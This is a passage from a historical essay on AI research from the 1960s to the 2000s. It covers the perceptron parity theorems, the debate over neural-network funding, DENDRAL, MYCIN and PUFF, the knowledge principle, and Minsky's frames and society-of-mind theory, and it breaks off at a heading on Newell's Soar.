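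The general version of this problem is parity, deciding whether an odd number of points are on. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of n points only if at least one of its association units depends on all n. If every unit depends on fewer points, no choice of weights will work, however many units there are.

The proof uses the fact that parity depends only on how many points are on. If some set of weights works, its average over every rearrangement of the points also works. After averaging, the weighted sum depends only on m, the number of points that are on. If no association unit depends on more than k points, this sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the correct answer alternates between "no" and "yes", so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do so at most k times, so k must be at least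 n.

A perceptron with suitable units can compute parity, but one solution uses a unit for every possible group of points. For 20 points, that means more than a million units and weights as large as 524,288. Minsky and Papert also showed that no fixed limit on the number of points per unit allows a perceptron to decide whether figures of every size are in one piece.

These theorems do not apply to networks with more layers. Such a network can compute the parity of each pair of points, combine the results in pairs, and continue until one answer remains, without any unit having more than two inputs. But nobody had a good way to train it. The book called the extension to several layers "sterile", though this was an intuitive judgment, not a theorem. Two years later, in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) suspected that no method of successive small improvements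 could train such networks, but admitted that they could neither prove this nor state it precisely. Researchers showed in the 1980s that they were wrong.

### Funding, rivalry and the historians' dispute

*Perceptrons* is commonly said to have ended research on neural networks by proving that they could not work. In 1996 the sociologist Olazaran argued in *Social Studies of Science* that this account became the official history because symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit symbols, had by then become an established field with its own funding and authorities. Researchers could have read the book's theorems as a reason to study networks with more layers. When work on neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the history to suit the new situation.

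Money was part of the rivalry. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the main US military sponsor of computing research, gave MIT about $2.2 million in 1963 for a project that included Minsky's group. Rosenblatt depended largely on the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, an official there, described how much larger ARPA's support for symbolic AI was, in remarks quoted by Olazaran and cited in KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*. In 1988 Papert acknowledged that some hostility lay behind *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, and that they had thought money and effort were being wasted on perceptrons.

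The dates support Olazaran's view that the theorems were not decisive, since some researchers had moved on well before 1969. Nils Nilsson published a textbook on perceptron-like systems, *Learning Machines*, in 1965. By the following year, his group at the Stanford Research Institute was beginning work on Shakey, the robot for which he and Fikes later wrote STRIPS. But rivalry doesn't fully explain the shift either, because researchers who stayed with networks still had no satisfactory way to train several layers.

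### The case against small adjustments

Minsky and Papert also raised a more basic objection in 1971, arguing that repeated small adjustments were the wrong model of learning. A child who has memorised a hundred sums has not learned to add, because adding requires a procedure that works on new numbers. People also often learn from one explanation. A child told just once that elephants in Brazil have two trunks may remember the claim and object to it indignantly a year later.

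They saw practice in the same way. A learner who seems to improve gradually may be making many separate changes to a plan. They wrote that a child takes perhaps 15 minutes to learn to walk on stilts, but only five if told to keep pulling the stilts up.

Minsky and Papert called learning by numerical adjustment "terminal learning", because it produces only a list of numbers. Each weight depends on all the others and means nothing by itself, so the rest of a program cannot reason about what was learned or build on it. Their laboratory had avoided experiments with learning systems that seemed theoretically unsound, because they believed that learning was not the real problem and that researchers first needed to know more about how a program should form and use descriptions. They expected the problem of learning to disappear once researchers knew how to construct the right descriptions, since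 programs could then construct and remember them too.

Their preferred example was a program by their student Patrick Winston, which learned concepts from scenes made of toy blocks. The program described each scene as a network of objects and relations, compared this network with its current description of the concept, and changed that description to account for the most important difference. It learned what an arch is from only four examples.

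| Scene | What the teacher says | What the program changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two upright blocks support a brick | This is an arch | Stores the description |
| The upright blocks touch | This is not an arch | The uprights must not touch |
| The uprights do not support the top block | This is not an arch | The uprights must support the top |
| The top block is a wedge | This is an arch | The top can be any prism, the smallest known class that includes bricks and wedges |

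The program could then use "arch" as a single term when describing larger structures, which a list of weights would not have allowed. But Winston had supplied relations such as "supports" and "touches", and the teacher chose examples that differed from an arch in one important way. This help shortened the learning for the same reason that good differences shortened the search in GPS. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that their learning programs had many built-in ideas.

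Their criticism applied to the networks of their time, which could neither learn a procedure nor form new concepts from old ones. It was weaker as evidence about learning in general, because it relied on a few informal observations of children. They called their account of practice extreme and conceded that nobody knew how much repetition people need. Much larger networks later acquired general procedures through small adjustments.

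### Learning outside the main laboratories

Research on learning continued, much of it in electrical engineering and statistics under the name of pattern recognition. Bernard Widrow of Stanford developed a learning rule in 1960 that engineers later used in filters for telephone lines. Richard Duda and Peter Hart published a standard textbook on pattern classification in 1973, and in the 1970s an IBM group trained statistical models to recognise speech.

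The survey *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) found research on learning in many scientific communities, which used the same terms in different senses. Its examples include a program that learned to filter out a mother's heartbeat so that doctors could hear the fetus's weaker one. But each successful program was tailored to its task, and the survey concluded that the search for efficient, powerful and general methods had "come only a short way".

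Symbolic learning continued inside AI. Meta-DENDRAL, a companion to the chemistry program DENDRAL, studied molecules of known structure and produced rules about how they break apart in a mass spectrometer. Chemists published some of these rules in 1976. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared rules for diagnosing soybean diseases that a program had learned from 290 cases with rules obtained by interviewing an expert. The learned rules gave the right diagnosis in 97.6 per cent of the test cases, and the expert's rules in 71.8 per cent.

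"Set aside" is therefore accurate only for learning by adjusting numerical parameters, and only in one group of laboratories. The researchers there had the strongest hopes for general intelligence, and they largely stopped trying to achieve it this way.

### Why should machines learn?

By the late 1970s, many researchers thought it more practical to tell a program what it needed to know. Feigenbaum, who led the work on DENDRAL at Stanford, called this "knowledge acquisition", and in 1977 he described it as the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence. A program could acquire knowledge by learning from examples, but usually a programmer interviewed an expert.

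Samuel came to a similar view. In a draft epilogue to his checkers papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that the program's later learning method had never fulfilled his hopes. Even players below master level had learned to lead it into positions it handled badly. He considered its progress "more a triumph of brute speed" than proof of the method's merit, and regretted that he had never given it the reasoning of expert players.

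Simon questioned the value of machine learning in the essay *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983). He defined learning as a change that lets a system do the same task, or similar ones, better the next time. People learn slowly, and each person has to start again because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. But people can copy a working program to any number of computers within minutes. He therefore saw little reason to make computers learn what people could program into them. He made exceptions for research on human learning and for the discovery of things nobody yet knew, a subject he worked on himself.

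The argument about copying is sound, but it also supports learning, because a machine that has learned something slowly can be copied too. The argument against learning applies only where people can write down what they know. Samuel found in the 1960s that the best checkers players were "quite unable to express their immense knowledge", and much of vision and speech is at least as hard to describe.

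### The revival

Simon's essay appeared in a book that grew out of a 1980 workshop at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers on symbolic learning had begun to organise as a field. Interest in neural networks revived soon afterwards. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed how a network could store memories as stable patterns of activity. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known as a way to train networks with several layers. Paul Werbos had described the method for such networks in his 1974 thesis, but few people had noticed.

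Backpropagation replaces the perceptron's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. The chain rule then gives the effect of each weight on the error, working backwards through the layers from the output. The program changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This assigns credit to the hidden units, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used it to train networks on parity. It does not guarantee finding the best weights, but in practice it often found good ones.

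Two years later Richard Sutton published a general theory of learning from the differences between successive predictions. Samuel had used the same idea in the 1950s, when his program compared its score for a position with the score it calculated one turn later.

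## The turn to expert knowledge, 1965 to 1980

GPS had lost power in logic when Ernst and Newell extended it to other subjects, and by the late 1960s researchers suspected that this was a general rule. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment of the field at the start of its second decade, Feigenbaum (1968) described a kind of "law of nature" by which a program's power falls as its generality rises. He thought power came from information about the particular task. Newell stated the same inverse relation in 1969 and explained that a method can gain power by exploiting the conditions in a problem's statement, but it then works only on problems that meet those conditions.

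Suppose a safe opens with three numbers, each from 0 to 99. If nothing happens until all three are right, a thief may have to try a million combinations. If the lock clicks whenever one number is right, the thief can find the numbers one at a time in at most 300 tries, but this method works only on safes that click.

### Weak methods

Newell's weak methods differ in how much a user must tell them about a task.

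| Method | What the user must supply | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Generate-and-test | A way to produce candidates, and a test that recognises a solution | Tries candidates until one passes |
| Hill climbing | A way to make small changes to a candidate, and a way to tell which of two candidates is better | Keeps each change that brings an improvement |
| Heuristic search | Operators that build a solution step by step, and a way to judge unfinished solutions | Extends the most promising ones |
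| Means-ends analysis | Operators, differences from the goal, and a table that connects the two | Chooses operators that reduce a difference |

A problem solver can open a combination lock by hill climbing if each dial clicks at its correct setting; otherwise it can only generate combinations and test them. Simple hill climbing fails on Rubik's Cube because none of the scores Korf tried showed which of two positions was closer to the solution.

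Newell hoped to explain every method as an improvement on generate-and-test. Bennett and Dietterich later tried to do this in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* by moving knowledge from the test into the generator. To solve x + 4 = 10, for example, one program could generate whole numbers and test each one, while another could subtract 4 from 10 and generate only 6. The second program is much faster, but the first can solve a different equation if someone changes only the test. Bennett and Dietterich derived several weak methods largely this way, though they sometimes had to reformulate the program in other ways.

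Few researchers disputed that weak methods were too weak by themselves. Sacerdoti, who worked on automatic planning, considered them insufficient in practice for any problem of significant complexity. But the inverse relation between generality and power applies to a single method, and a program can contain many. Amarel suggested another way to avoid this trade-off in *Discussion of the Paper "Artificial Intelligence"*, a reply to Feigenbaum's 1968 talk. He expected that a machine able to change its own representation of a problem would combine great generality with great power, though nobody yet knew how to build one.

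### Molecules from fragments

Feigenbaum, a former doctoral student of Simon's, wanted to study how scientists form hypotheses instead of using the puzzles and games that Newell and Simon had used. In 1965 he told Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, that he was looking for a suitable problem. According to *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), Lederberg was involved in NASA's plans to look for life on Mars with a mass spectrometer, and wanted a way to identify compounds that no library on Earth listed. The resulting program never went to Mars, because NASA settled the design of its 1975 mission before any computer fit for space could run it.

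A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each kind in a molecule but not how they are connected. Four carbon atoms, eight hydrogens and one oxygen can form 11 different molecules, not counting those that contain rings. To find out which one is in a sample, a chemist can use a mass spectrometer, which breaks the molecules apart with a beam of electrons and sorts the charged fragments by mass. The resulting mass spectrum shows how abundant the fragments of each mass are. The chemist then looks for a structure that would break into those fragments.

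Working out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum is a different kind of problem from the ones GPS attempted. GPS needed a goal to compare its present state with, but the chemist doesn't yet know the structure that is the goal. Amarel called such tasks problems of formation, in which one constructs an object that satisfies certain conditions. He observed that most progress had been on problems of derivation, such as proving theorems.

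DENDRAL therefore used generate-and-test. Its Structure Generator was based on an algorithm by Lederberg that produces every possible arrangement of a given set of atoms without repeating any. The generator left out arrangements that chemists know to be unstable, but used no knowledge of mass spectrometry. A second part, the Predictor, used a general theory of how molecules break up to calculate the spectrum each candidate should produce, then compared it with the measured one.

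In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg described how this general design performed on amino acids when helped by a crude theory of fragmentation that ruled out candidates early. Threonine had 1,758 possible structures, of which 238 were chemically plausible. The program generated two of these and ranked the right one first. It did less well on leucine, which had about 10,000 possible structures. It generated 288 and ranked the right one joint second, though the final test eliminated 277 of them.

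With larger molecules, the design failed because the generator produced too many candidates and each test took too long. The researchers first tried running the Predictor on incomplete structures, so that the program could abandon bad candidates early. This also failed, because the program's knowledge was in a form that it could not use at the right time. The Predictor was slow, and its theory was most useful for the ends of a molecule, whereas the generator started from the middle and worked outwards.

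### The Planner

To solve this, a new part of the program, the Planner, first applied chemists' rules to the spectrum to work out pieces of the molecule. The generator then treated each piece as a single large atom and had to arrange only what remained.

The rule for ketones shows how this worked. A ketone has a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom, with a chain of carbon atoms on either side. The carbon and oxygen together have a mass of 28. The molecule tends to break on one side or the other of this pair, so the spectrum should contain two fragments, each made up of the pair and one chain. Since both fragments include the pair, their masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28.

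For example, 2-butanone has a mass of 72, and its chains have masses of 15 and 29. The two fragments have masses of 43 and 57, which add up to 100, 28 more than the mass of the molecule. If the Planner finds such a pair of peaks, and also finds peaks for the two chains by themselves, it classifies the molecule as a ketone and calculates the mass of each chain. For 2-butanone, this process left only the correct structure out of 11 possible ones. For 3-nonanone, it left seven out of 1,936, and the Predictor ranked the correct one first.

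These rules came largely from chemists. Lederberg started with his own knowledge, then showed the program to Carl Djerassi, an authority on mass spectrometry at Stanford. According to Lindsay and colleagues, Djerassi saw that the program was stupid but that it ran. The researchers asked him what he knew about the problem that they had not put into the program. He assigned members of his laboratory to help, and one of them, Alan Duffield, worked with Buchanan almost daily.

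### Thirty thousand times faster

Amines, which contain a nitrogen atom, were harder than ketones because nitrogen forms three bonds and oxygen only two, so the atoms can be arranged in many more ways. The Planner checked 31 possible central pieces for an amine against the spectrum and discarded any that did not fit. The researchers also gave it data from nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses magnetic fields to detect particular groups of atoms. The Planner used these data to count the molecule's methyl groups, each a carbon atom with three hydrogens.

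| Molecule | Possible structures | Left by mass-spectrum rules | Left after adding magnetic-resonance data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-n-propylamine | 507 | 2 | 1 |
| Tri-n-pentylamine | 124,906 | 40 | 1 |
| N-methyl-bis-2-ethylhexylamine | 830,219 | 2,340 | 24 |
| Di-n-decyl ether | 11,428,365 | 22,366 | 1 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecylamine | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialised methods solved amine problems up to 30,000 times faster than the program's most general ones. The specialised methods took about half a second for an average amine, so at the upper end of that estimate the general methods would have taken about four hours.

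The last row gives the most dramatic result, but the mass-spectrum rules contributed little to it. They reduced the number of candidates by a factor of 11, and the magnetic-resonance data then reduced it by a factor of more than a million. Each branch of a carbon chain ends in a methyl group, so the number of these groups shows how branched a molecule is. This molecule has one long unbranched chain, and the count eliminated every alternative. The program needed both a rule to interpret the count and a new measurement to provide it. Human experts with only the mass spectrum would have been no better able to identify the molecule. For tri-n-pentylamine, by contrast, the mass-spectrum rules accounted for most of the reduction, cutting the candidates by a factor of about 3,000.

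Chemists and programmers had slowly worked out the earlier rules for ketones by hand. For amines, alcohols, ethers and two families of sulphur compounds, the researchers wrote a program called the Planning Rule Generator. They chose the relevant part of the general theory of mass spectrometry, and the program derived the specialised rules from it. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared this use of general theory to produce specialised rules with Simon's account of how organisations make decisions. In that account, an organisation handles a new problem by general problem solving, but develops a routine if the problem keeps coming up.

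### The big switch

Feigenbaum and colleagues used these results to address the question GPS had raised. One approach to generality was to seek universal methods and a universal representation. The opposite extreme was what Ernst and Newell had called the "big switch" hypothesis, which held that a general problem solver is a collection of specialists and a switch that selects the right one. Its supporters thought a general problem solver was too weak to be the basis of any program meant to perform at a high level.

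The argument for the big switch relied on human experts. People are the best general problem solvers known, but their problem solving is weak and shallow outside their specialities, and expertise in one field transfers only slightly to another. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra or mass spectra. This is good evidence that experts need specialised knowledge, but it doesn't show how they acquired it. The chess master had to learn chess and could have learned algebra instead.

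DENDRAL combined specialists for particular chemical families with general methods. Its Planner had a switch with one position for each family. When the program did not know the family, it guessed and backed up if the guess failed. A default position called on the general methods when there was no specialist. Feigenbaum and colleagues thought this was perhaps the most important position. DENDRAL rivalled the best human chemists on some families but performed like a novice or worse on most of chemistry.

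Later accounts were less balanced. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) quoted the passage about the weakness of general problem solvers as the group's own position. He left out that the 1971 paper had presented that view as one of two extremes and recommended a synthesis.

### MYCIN and reasoning under uncertainty

DENDRAL was an early expert system, a program that applies a store of specialist rules, usually taken from human experts, through a simple reasoning procedure. Edward Shortliffe worked with specialists in infectious disease to develop another, MYCIN, for his doctoral thesis at Stanford. It diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. Under one of its rules, if bacteria grown from a patient's blood were rod-shaped and gram-negative on a standard stain, and the patient's defences were weakened, MYCIN inferred with a certainty of 0.6 that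 the bacteria were *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN reasoned backwards, as the Logic Theorist had. To test a conclusion, the program looked for rules that would establish it and checked their conditions. If the facts it had did not settle a condition, the program either looked for rules about that condition or asked the doctor.

The number attached to a rule is a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly the expert believes the conclusion when the conditions hold. If the conditions are themselves uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the factor by their certainty. If two rules support the same conclusion with certainties a and b, the combined certainty is:

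a + b(1 − a)

Two rules with certainties of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.76, because the second removes 40 per cent of the doubt left by the first. This is reasonable if the rules rely on separate evidence, but if both depend on the same finding, MYCIN counts it twice. Feigenbaum admitted that the scheme was ad hoc, but thought it mattered more that experts and users found it natural than that it was rigorous.

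Doctors could ask MYCIN why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the relevant rules. Feigenbaum believed that no doctor would have accepted the program without these explanations. The explanations also helped the experts improve it. With TEIRESIAS, a companion program by Randall Davis, an expert who disagreed with a diagnosis could trace the reasoning back to the faulty rule and correct it.

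In a preliminary evaluation, a majority of expert judges rated MYCIN's decisions as the same as, or as good as, their own in 90 per cent of cases. Victor Yu and colleagues published a stricter evaluation in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. Eight specialists in meningitis judged treatments for ten patients without knowing which came from MYCIN and which from people. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the faculty, but they are enough to suggest that it was comparable. The low scores for both also show how much the experts disagreed.

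### PUFF: new rules, same reasoning

MYCIN kept its rules separate from the procedure that applied them, so the Stanford researchers could remove the rules about infections and use the procedure for something else. They used it to build PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. PUFF used measurements of the flow and volume of a patient's breath to determine whether the lungs were diseased, how badly, and in what way.

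PUFF had 55 rules, none of which appeared in any medical textbook. Programmers drew them out of an expert in lung function by going through 100 cases with him. He was sometimes surprised or frustrated by the wrong diagnoses that followed from the rules he had given. When the researchers tested PUFF on 150 other cases, it agreed with an expert in about 90 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the disease and on whether the two had to agree exactly about its severity or could differ by one degree. This measures how well PUFF imitated an expert, which is not quite the same as how often its diagnoses were correct. Building PUFF took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 weeks of work by the programmers.

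PUFF was good evidence that specialist knowledge determines what a program can do, because it kept MYCIN's reasoning procedure and replaced the rules about infections with rules about lungs. But PUFF also achieved some of what Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted from GPS, which had likewise separated a general core from a description of each task. The same procedure worked on a new subject, although both subjects were areas of medical diagnosis and so had much in common.

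### The knowledge principle

Feigenbaum concluded from these programs that an intelligent program owes its power mainly to a specialist's knowledge, and only very secondarily to the generality and power of its reasoning method. He argued that programs "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor." This view became known as the knowledge principle, and Lindsay and colleagues also apply it to human intelligence.

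The idea had developed gradually. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, had already attributed much of DENDRAL's power to its vast chemical knowledge. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1967 other AI researchers would tell him DENDRAL sounded like good chemistry and ask what it had to do with AI. Ten years later, Stefik and Martin (1977), in *A Review of Knowledge Based Problem Solving*, described it as generally accepted that programs need extensive domain knowledge to perform well on complex subjects. In the same year, Goldstein and Papert wrote of a change of paradigm from a strategy based on powerful methods to one based on knowledge.

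Knowledge also seemed able to replace computing speed. SU/X, another program from Feigenbaum's group, worked out the identity, position and speed of objects from the signals they gave off, in an application whose details were classified. It used prior knowledge of the situation to predict the signals. This avoided a combinatorial explosion that, according to Feigenbaum, drove signal-processing engineers to seek the largest computers available. SU/X performed at an expert level, but only on simulated data.

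In 1987 Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat explained why they expected so little knowledge to transfer between subjects. Much of what experts know comes from long searches by themselves or others, and remembering a result takes far less work than repeating the search. Keeping only the knowledge that applies to every subject would lose most of its power to narrow the next search. This is the same inverse relation between generality and power, applied to knowledge instead of methods.

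### How strong the evidence was

These programs are strong evidence for the first half of the knowledge principle, that high performance requires a great deal of specific knowledge. Supporting the second half, that the method matters little, would require showing that several reasoning methods perform about equally well when given the same knowledge. The Stanford researchers mostly kept the basic method and added knowledge. Their results show that knowledge helped, but not that a better method would have helped less.

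DENDRAL even provides some evidence against the second half. Feigenbaum and colleagues explained that the Planner's amine rules contained theoretical knowledge that the Predictor already had in a more general form. Apart from the magnetic-resonance rules, much of the gain in speed therefore came from using the same chemistry earlier and in a more convenient form. Bennett and Dietterich described this as moving knowledge from the test into the generator. The change improved the method as much as it added knowledge.

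DENDRAL still needed its general generator for molecules outside the specialists' families, although for many amines the Planner's conclusions left only one possible structure and nothing to search. By 1977 the generator, which was general within chemistry, had become a valuable tool on its own and one of DENDRAL's greatest successes. Chemists could give its latest version, CONGEN, whatever they knew about a molecule, and it would list every structure that fitted. Feigenbaum wrote that no human could rival it at this task. By contrast, when DENDRAL had to interpret instrument data itself, it matched experts on only a few families of molecules.

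The choice of task also helped DENDRAL. Its researchers had picked a narrow problem with a clear measure of success, and chemists already had an excellent way to represent it, using diagrams of atoms and bonds. Few subjects give researchers so much to start with. Lindsay and colleagues, who include three of DENDRAL's original builders, concede that its success while general systems were failing did not settle which approach was better.

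The turn to knowledge did not eliminate weak methods. Feigenbaum found generate-and-test in all of his group's programs and endorsed Newell and Simon's description of it as a law of the field. In *A Universal Weak Method* (1983), Laird and Newell suggested that the weak methods may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems. They proposed a single organisation that would behave like whichever weak method suited the knowledge available about a task.

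## Many mechanisms or one architecture: Minsky and Newell, 1961 to 2006

Feigenbaum responded to the weakness of GPS by adding specialist knowledge to a simple method. Marvin Minsky and Allen Newell agreed that intelligence needs a great deal of knowledge but disagreed about what kind of system could use it. Minsky came to believe that a mind is a collection of many different mechanisms, with no single principle behind them. Newell looked for one architecture, a fixed set of basic structures and processes that would behave in many different ways depending on the knowledge in it.

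### Minsky's survey of 1961

GPS was about four years old when Minsky warned against relying on any one mechanism. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), a survey of the field, he sorted its problems into five areas: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He expected a program to need all five. Pattern recognition, for instance, would help it choose a method that suited the problem, and planning would replace one huge search with several small ones.

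Minsky used hill climbing to explain how a single mechanism fails. The great advantage of hill climbing is that the work of testing small changes grows only in proportion to the number of variables. But on hard problems, most small changes make no difference to the score and a few make a large one. Minsky called this the mesa phenomenon, because a graph of the scores would be mostly flat tableland. On level ground, a hill climber cannot tell which direction to take. He predicted that "all simple, unitary, notions of how to build an intelligent machine will fail" at some modest level of difficulty.

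He probably did not mean GPS, since he expected that programs that break a problem into a sequence of goals would extend more smoothly to harder problems. He described GPS as a "character-method machine", which classifies a problem and then looks up methods for that class in a table. In GPS, the classes are the differences and the table is the table of connections.

Even at its height, the expectation that general methods would suffice did not require a single method. Minsky wanted several, and in 1967 he was still confident enough to predict success within a generation. But none of his five areas depended on a particular subject, and this was the part of his view that changed most over the next ten years.

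### Power and knowledge

In the late 1960s, Minsky, Papert and their students built a robot that used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy a structure of children's blocks. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces much of Minsky's later theory to this project. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, and no single method of seeing worked well by itself. It could rarely work out a block's shape from the image alone, so it also had to use knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

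The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* reported that programs no longer divided cleanly into parts such as pattern recognition, search, learning and planning. Minsky had used nearly the same list to organise the field in 1961. On harder and more practical problems, events at one level kept requiring attention at another.

In their 1971 progress report, Minsky and Papert drew a more general conclusion from the programs that proved theorems by a uniform procedure. Such a program might start from a set of facts about pencils, desks and houses. It performed presentably as long as the facts were few and carefully chosen, but a larger or less tidy collection brought on the combinatorial explosion. They distinguished two ways to improve it:

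- The power strategy improves the general machinery, for example with parallel computers, better forms of resolution or better ways to search a tree. The improvements do not depend on what the facts are about.
- The knowledge strategy looks for better ways to express, recognise and use particular kinds of knowledge.

Minsky and Papert preferred the knowledge strategy, but they called the contrast a caricature and said nobody held either position in its extreme form. They reissued the report as a book in 1974, and Goldstein and Papert quoted the passage from it to describe the whole field's change of direction.

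Minsky and Papert's position resembled Feigenbaum's knowledge principle, but Feigenbaum stressed what experts know about a subject, whereas they were at least as interested in knowledge about how to use other knowledge. They suggested that very intelligent people may have much the same general thinking processes as a child. Such people may differ because they have learned to organise what they know and to keep their general methods from producing elaborate but irrelevant deductions.

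They gave the example of an engineer who analyses a vibrating system. The engineer first assumes that every part is perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. The equations give an infinite resistance at one frequency, which is impossible. But the engineer has seen this before and knows that it indicates a resonance near that frequency, so he or she switches to a model that includes damping. This second model is probably very wrong at distant frequencies, but it gives a sensible answer near the resonance. Both models are false, and the engineer succeeds by knowing when to use each one and what its failures mean. A uniform theorem prover, which treats its starting facts as true, has no obvious way to do this.

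Minsky and Papert called such simplified models "micro-worlds" and planned to build a collection of them. They recognised that the common-sense knowledge needed to get to an airport or change a tyre could fill a small book, and that each new area would need another. They did not expect new problems to become easy for a program until it had as much general knowledge as a child acquires in elementary school.

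### Frames

In 1974 Minsky proposed storing such knowledge in frames. A frame describes a familiar kind of object or situation. It has slots for the parts, and the slots can contain default values, which the program assumes until it finds evidence against them. Several frames can share slots. A program might have one frame for each view of a cube, all sharing slots for the same six faces, so that it would not have to start again when the view changed.

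Goldstein and Papert explained how frames could help with understanding language. A frame for "tickle" has slots for the person who tickles, the person tickled and the instrument. In the sentence "John tickled the girl with the feather", a feather fits the instrument slot because people often tickle with feathers. The sentence "John tickled the girl with the funny nose" has the same grammar, but a nose is an unlikely instrument, and it fits the frame for "girl", which includes a person's appearance. Both frames therefore support the reading in which the nose belongs to the girl.

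The example shows why a program needs more than grammar to understand a sentence. Someone also has to write down a lot of knowledge, since even this sentence requires facts about feathers, noses and tickling. The program then has to determine which of its many frames apply. Scott Fahlman, then a student at MIT, discussed that problem in an essay that Minsky included in the original version of his paper.

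### The society of mind

In 1962 Newell wrote that a problem solver "should be a single personality, wandering over a goal net", like an explorer who carries everything with him. Minsky and Papert began to work out the opposite idea in the early 1970s. By 1976 they had drafted a substantial part of a book, but they abandoned it because the ideas were not ready, and Minsky continued alone. *The Society of Mind* (1986) attributes the power of intelligence to "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". In the *Prologue*, Minsky describes a mind as made up of agents, small processes that each do something simple enough to need no thought.

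The book's main example, in the section *The World of Blocks*, is a child building a tower. An agent called Builder is in control, but the job is too complicated for it alone, so it activates other agents. One of them, Add, puts another block on the tower. Add activates agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and these depend on still others for seeing and moving. Builder seems from the outside to know how to build towers, but all it does is turn other agents on and off in a suitable order.

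Agents can also conflict, as when an agent called Play controls both Builder and Wrecker, which knocks towers down. If neither prevails for some time, Play loses influence and an agent for eating may take over. Minsky preferred this to averaging the two demands, since half-wrecking a tower would satisfy neither.

Minsky kept means-ends analysis in his theory, in mechanisms he called "difference-engines", and Singh interprets him as placing them at every level of the mind. But different agents describe the world in different ways, so there is no single way to compare a state with a goal. The theory therefore needs many kinds of difference-engine, along with mechanisms for other purposes:

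- A K-line reactivates a set of agents that were active when the mind solved an earlier problem. It can restore the whole approach, including what the mind learned from false starts.
- A censor blocks a line of thought that has led to trouble before. Minsky suspected that much of what people know is about what not to do.
- A "B-brain" monitors the rest of the mind and intervenes if it is going round in circles.

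*The Emotion Machine* (2006) concentrated on how a mind switches between ways of thinking. Minsky treated emotional states as different ways of thinking, each of which turns some mental resources on and others off. In his theory, some processes recognise types of difficulty and others select a suitable response. A person might reason by analogy if a problem resembles an old one, or divide the problem into parts if it is too large. A draft of the chapter *Common Sense* contrasts this switching with a typical program, which stops when it lacks some piece of knowledge.

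The mechanism in Minsky's later theory is much like the character-method machine of 1961, since both classify a difficulty and then look up a response. In GPS the response was an operator, but in the later theory it could be an entirely different way of thinking.

### Does a mind of many parts need many principles?

Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, gave his fullest argument against a single principle:

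1. Every method and every way to represent knowledge works well on some problems and badly on others. Two armchairs of the same shape are alike to someone who wants to sit down, but not to someone who has to carry one upstairs.
2. Ordinary thinking uses several kinds of knowledge at once. "Mary gave Jack the book" calls to mind a scene, the movement of a hand, the usual course of giving, and the pair's likely motives.
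3. A system with only one method cannot recover when that method fails.
4. The brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution and contains thousands of specialised parts. Researchers should therefore take biology as their model, and stop imitating physicists who look for the simplest unifying laws.

Minsky concluded that researchers should build systems from many types of component and work on how to manage them. He argued that neither side in the dispute over neural networks had an approach that was enough on its own. Logic could not use near misses and analogies, while networks with little built-in structure seemed unable to parse a sentence or pursue several goals. Much larger networks have since overcome many of the limits he described.

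The first three steps are good reasons to think that a versatile mind needs many methods, but they do not show that the methods must have many origins. The fourth step even suggests they could share one, because evolution is a simple process in which organisms vary and those that leave more descendants pass on their characteristics. If one process could produce thousands of specialised parts, a general learning method might do something similar. Minsky had remarked in 1961 that plain hill climbing at one level might sometimes look like a sudden insight at another.

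Minsky could reply that knowing how evolution works explains little about how a brain works, just as knowing how a factory operates does not explain the engine it produces. This reply is strong if the aim is to understand a mind but weaker if the aim is to build one, because a builder with a process that produced the right parts would not need to design each part, or perhaps even understand it. Evolution also took an extremely long time, so the argument depends on whether some other general process could work much faster.

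Another objection is that hardly anyone tested Minsky's theory. Singh, who wanted more people to build such systems, reported few attempts to implement much of it by 2003. He attributed this partly to the book, which presents the theory in fragments and scatters the details of its mechanisms through the text. Pattie Maes had built a planning program directly inspired by the theory, but nobody had built a whole society of mind. In the late 1970s, Minsky defended the lack of detail by arguing that the field first needed better ideas about how a mind is organised overall. That was reasonable for a new theory, but it left no way to determine which of the proposed mechanisms were necessary. The theory is also hard to prove wrong because it can add another agent to account for each new observation.

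### Newell's answer: Soar

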